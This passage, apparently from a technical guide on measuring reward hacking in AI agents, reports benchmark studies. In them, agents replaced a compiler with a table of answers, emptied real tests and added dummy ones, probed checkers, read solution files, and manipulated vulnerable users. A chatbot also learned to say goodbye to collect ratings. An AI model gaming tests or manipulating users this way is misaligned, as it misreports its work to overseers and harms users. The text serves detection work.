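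Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured a gap of this kind for coding agents. Each of their 30 tasks has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check features one at a time, as often as it likes. The hidden tests combine the same features and add no requirements beyond the specification. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. A reference program passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible. The gap is

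$$\Delta = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{hidden pass rate}.$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explains only part of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$), and the group with the largest tasks has only eight.

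In one run, an agent that had to write a C compiler instead built a table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it picked the program with the best visible score. No model weights changed in these experiments, so selecting by a flawed score was enough to favor cheating.

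Most gaps between visible and hidden test scores had more ordinary causes. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features didn't work together. The researchers call every positive gap reward hacking, but they say this program wasn't a deliberate exploit. The gap shows that the visible score overstates how well the program works, but someone has to read the program to find out why.

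A hidden judgment can also miss some kinds of error. The researchers ran SpecBench on a compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, with a standard collection of more than 900 programs as its tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It failed hidden tests mainly because it accepted invalid programs, which the standard collection never checked for. In the same way, an audit that compares totals but never counts receipts would miss the 12 dropped receipts.

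In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for cheating. They ran 13 combinations of model and software five times on each of 20 long programming tasks, for a total of 1,300 runs. An AI judge read the full record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on what the code and commands did, not what the agent claimed. A score of at least 0.3 counted as an attempted exploit, such as probing the checking program or reading a solution file. A score of at least 0.85 meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. The exploit counted as successful if that work also earned the reward.

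| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted an exploit, including those below | 179 | 13.8% |
| Submitted a bypass | 132 | 10.2% |
| Earned the reward with one | 0 | 0% |

The rate of submitted bypasses ranged from 26.0% for GPT-5.5 to zero for MiniMax M2.7. In one run, the task required at least 3,000 passing tests, so the agent wrote a build script that emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones.

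The zero in the last row may be an undercount, because a bypass that left no trace would have looked like an honest success to both the defenses and the judge. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. The defenses also set only the final reward to zero, so a run they caught could still have a high partial score. A developer who trained on partial scores would then be rewarding the exploit.

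### Watching for over-optimization

A learned reward can keep rising after the agent's real performance has begun to fall, as happened in Choudhury's run. So the developer should train at several strengths and compare the learned reward with the held-out judgment at each one.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would mark a response with a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none optimized for hearts, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. They then added the prediction to the chatbot's reward with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each resulting version answered at least a million live prompts.

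| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one response in a thousand gets a heart. Per million responses, the strongest version earned about 280 more hearts and wrote "bye" in about 20,800 more responses. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished.

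The model learned to say goodbye partly because of a mistake in credit assignment. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, perhaps for everything that came before, but the training data credited it only to the message it was attached to. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3, but goodbyes had already nearly tripled at 0.1. At both weights, the model ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question as the baseline did. Simple counts of behavior therefore revealed the change at a lower weight, before hacking was obvious in the conversations.

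Averages can hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that models trained on simulated users learned to manipulate the vulnerable ones, even when they made up only 2% of users, and behaved normally with the rest. If an agent failed every vulnerable user and no one else, its average success rate would fall by at most two percentage points. The developer should also compare results by type of user and look closely at the highest-rated attempts.

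### Reading a falling correction rate

Once the agent is in use, the developer can track how often it asks clarifying questions, how often it hands over unfinished work, how many corrections it gets per task, and how many faults later audits find. Measuring the first two on a fixed set of tasks helps the developer avoid mistaking a change in users' requests for a change in the agent.

Asking more questions or fewer can be a sign that a model is avoiding something. Through monitoring, Cursor caught a model asking more questions to put off risky edits, while Meta's chatbot asked fewer. Unfinished work can also look nearly complete. In SWE-Marathon, one agent submitted a compiler as final when it passed 778 of 780 visible tests, although the task required it to pass all of them.

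Corrections per task are the hardest to interpret, because the rate depends on how many reports are faulty and on how many of those faults users catch. Suppose users correct 120 of every 1,000 expense reports before training. Two new agents, A and B, both cut this to 60:

| Per 1,000 reports | Before training | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Faulty reports that users correct | 120 | 60 | 60 |
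| Faulty reports that users accept | 180 | 90 | 240 |
| Faulty reports expected in an audit of 200 accepted ones | 41 | 19 | 51 |

Agent A makes half as many faulty reports, and users still catch 40% of them. Agent B makes as many as before, but users catch only 20%. The developer can't see the first row directly but can estimate it from the last. If $c$ is the share of reports that users correct and $u$ is the share of accepted reports in which the audit finds a fault, the total share of faulty reports is

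$$f = c + (1-c)\,u ,$$

assuming that users correct only faulty reports. For agent B, $u = 51/200$, so $f = 0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.255 = 0.30$. For agent A it is 0.15. Chance would rarely move the audit counts outside 11 to 27 for A and 39 to 63 for B, so 200 audits are enough to tell them apart. They have to be random, and the auditor has to open the folder of receipts.

The catch rate can fall after training even if the agent isn't hiding anything. Suppose that, before training, 220 reports had misread dates, which users catch half the time, and 80 others had missing receipts, which users catch one time in eight. Users would then correct 120 of the 300 faulty reports, or 40%. If training cuts the date faults to 100 and changes nothing else, they correct 60 of 180, or 33%. The rate falls only because a larger share of the remaining faults are hard to see. The developer should therefore calculate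 the catch rate separately for each kind of fault.

If users catch fewer faults of the same kind, either the reports or the users may have changed. To find out which, the developer can plant identical faults in reports by the old and new agents and have the same group of paid reviewers check them without knowing which agent wrote each report. If the reviewers catch a misread date in 40% of the old agent's reports but only 20% of the new agent's, the way the new agent presents its work makes the fault harder to notice.
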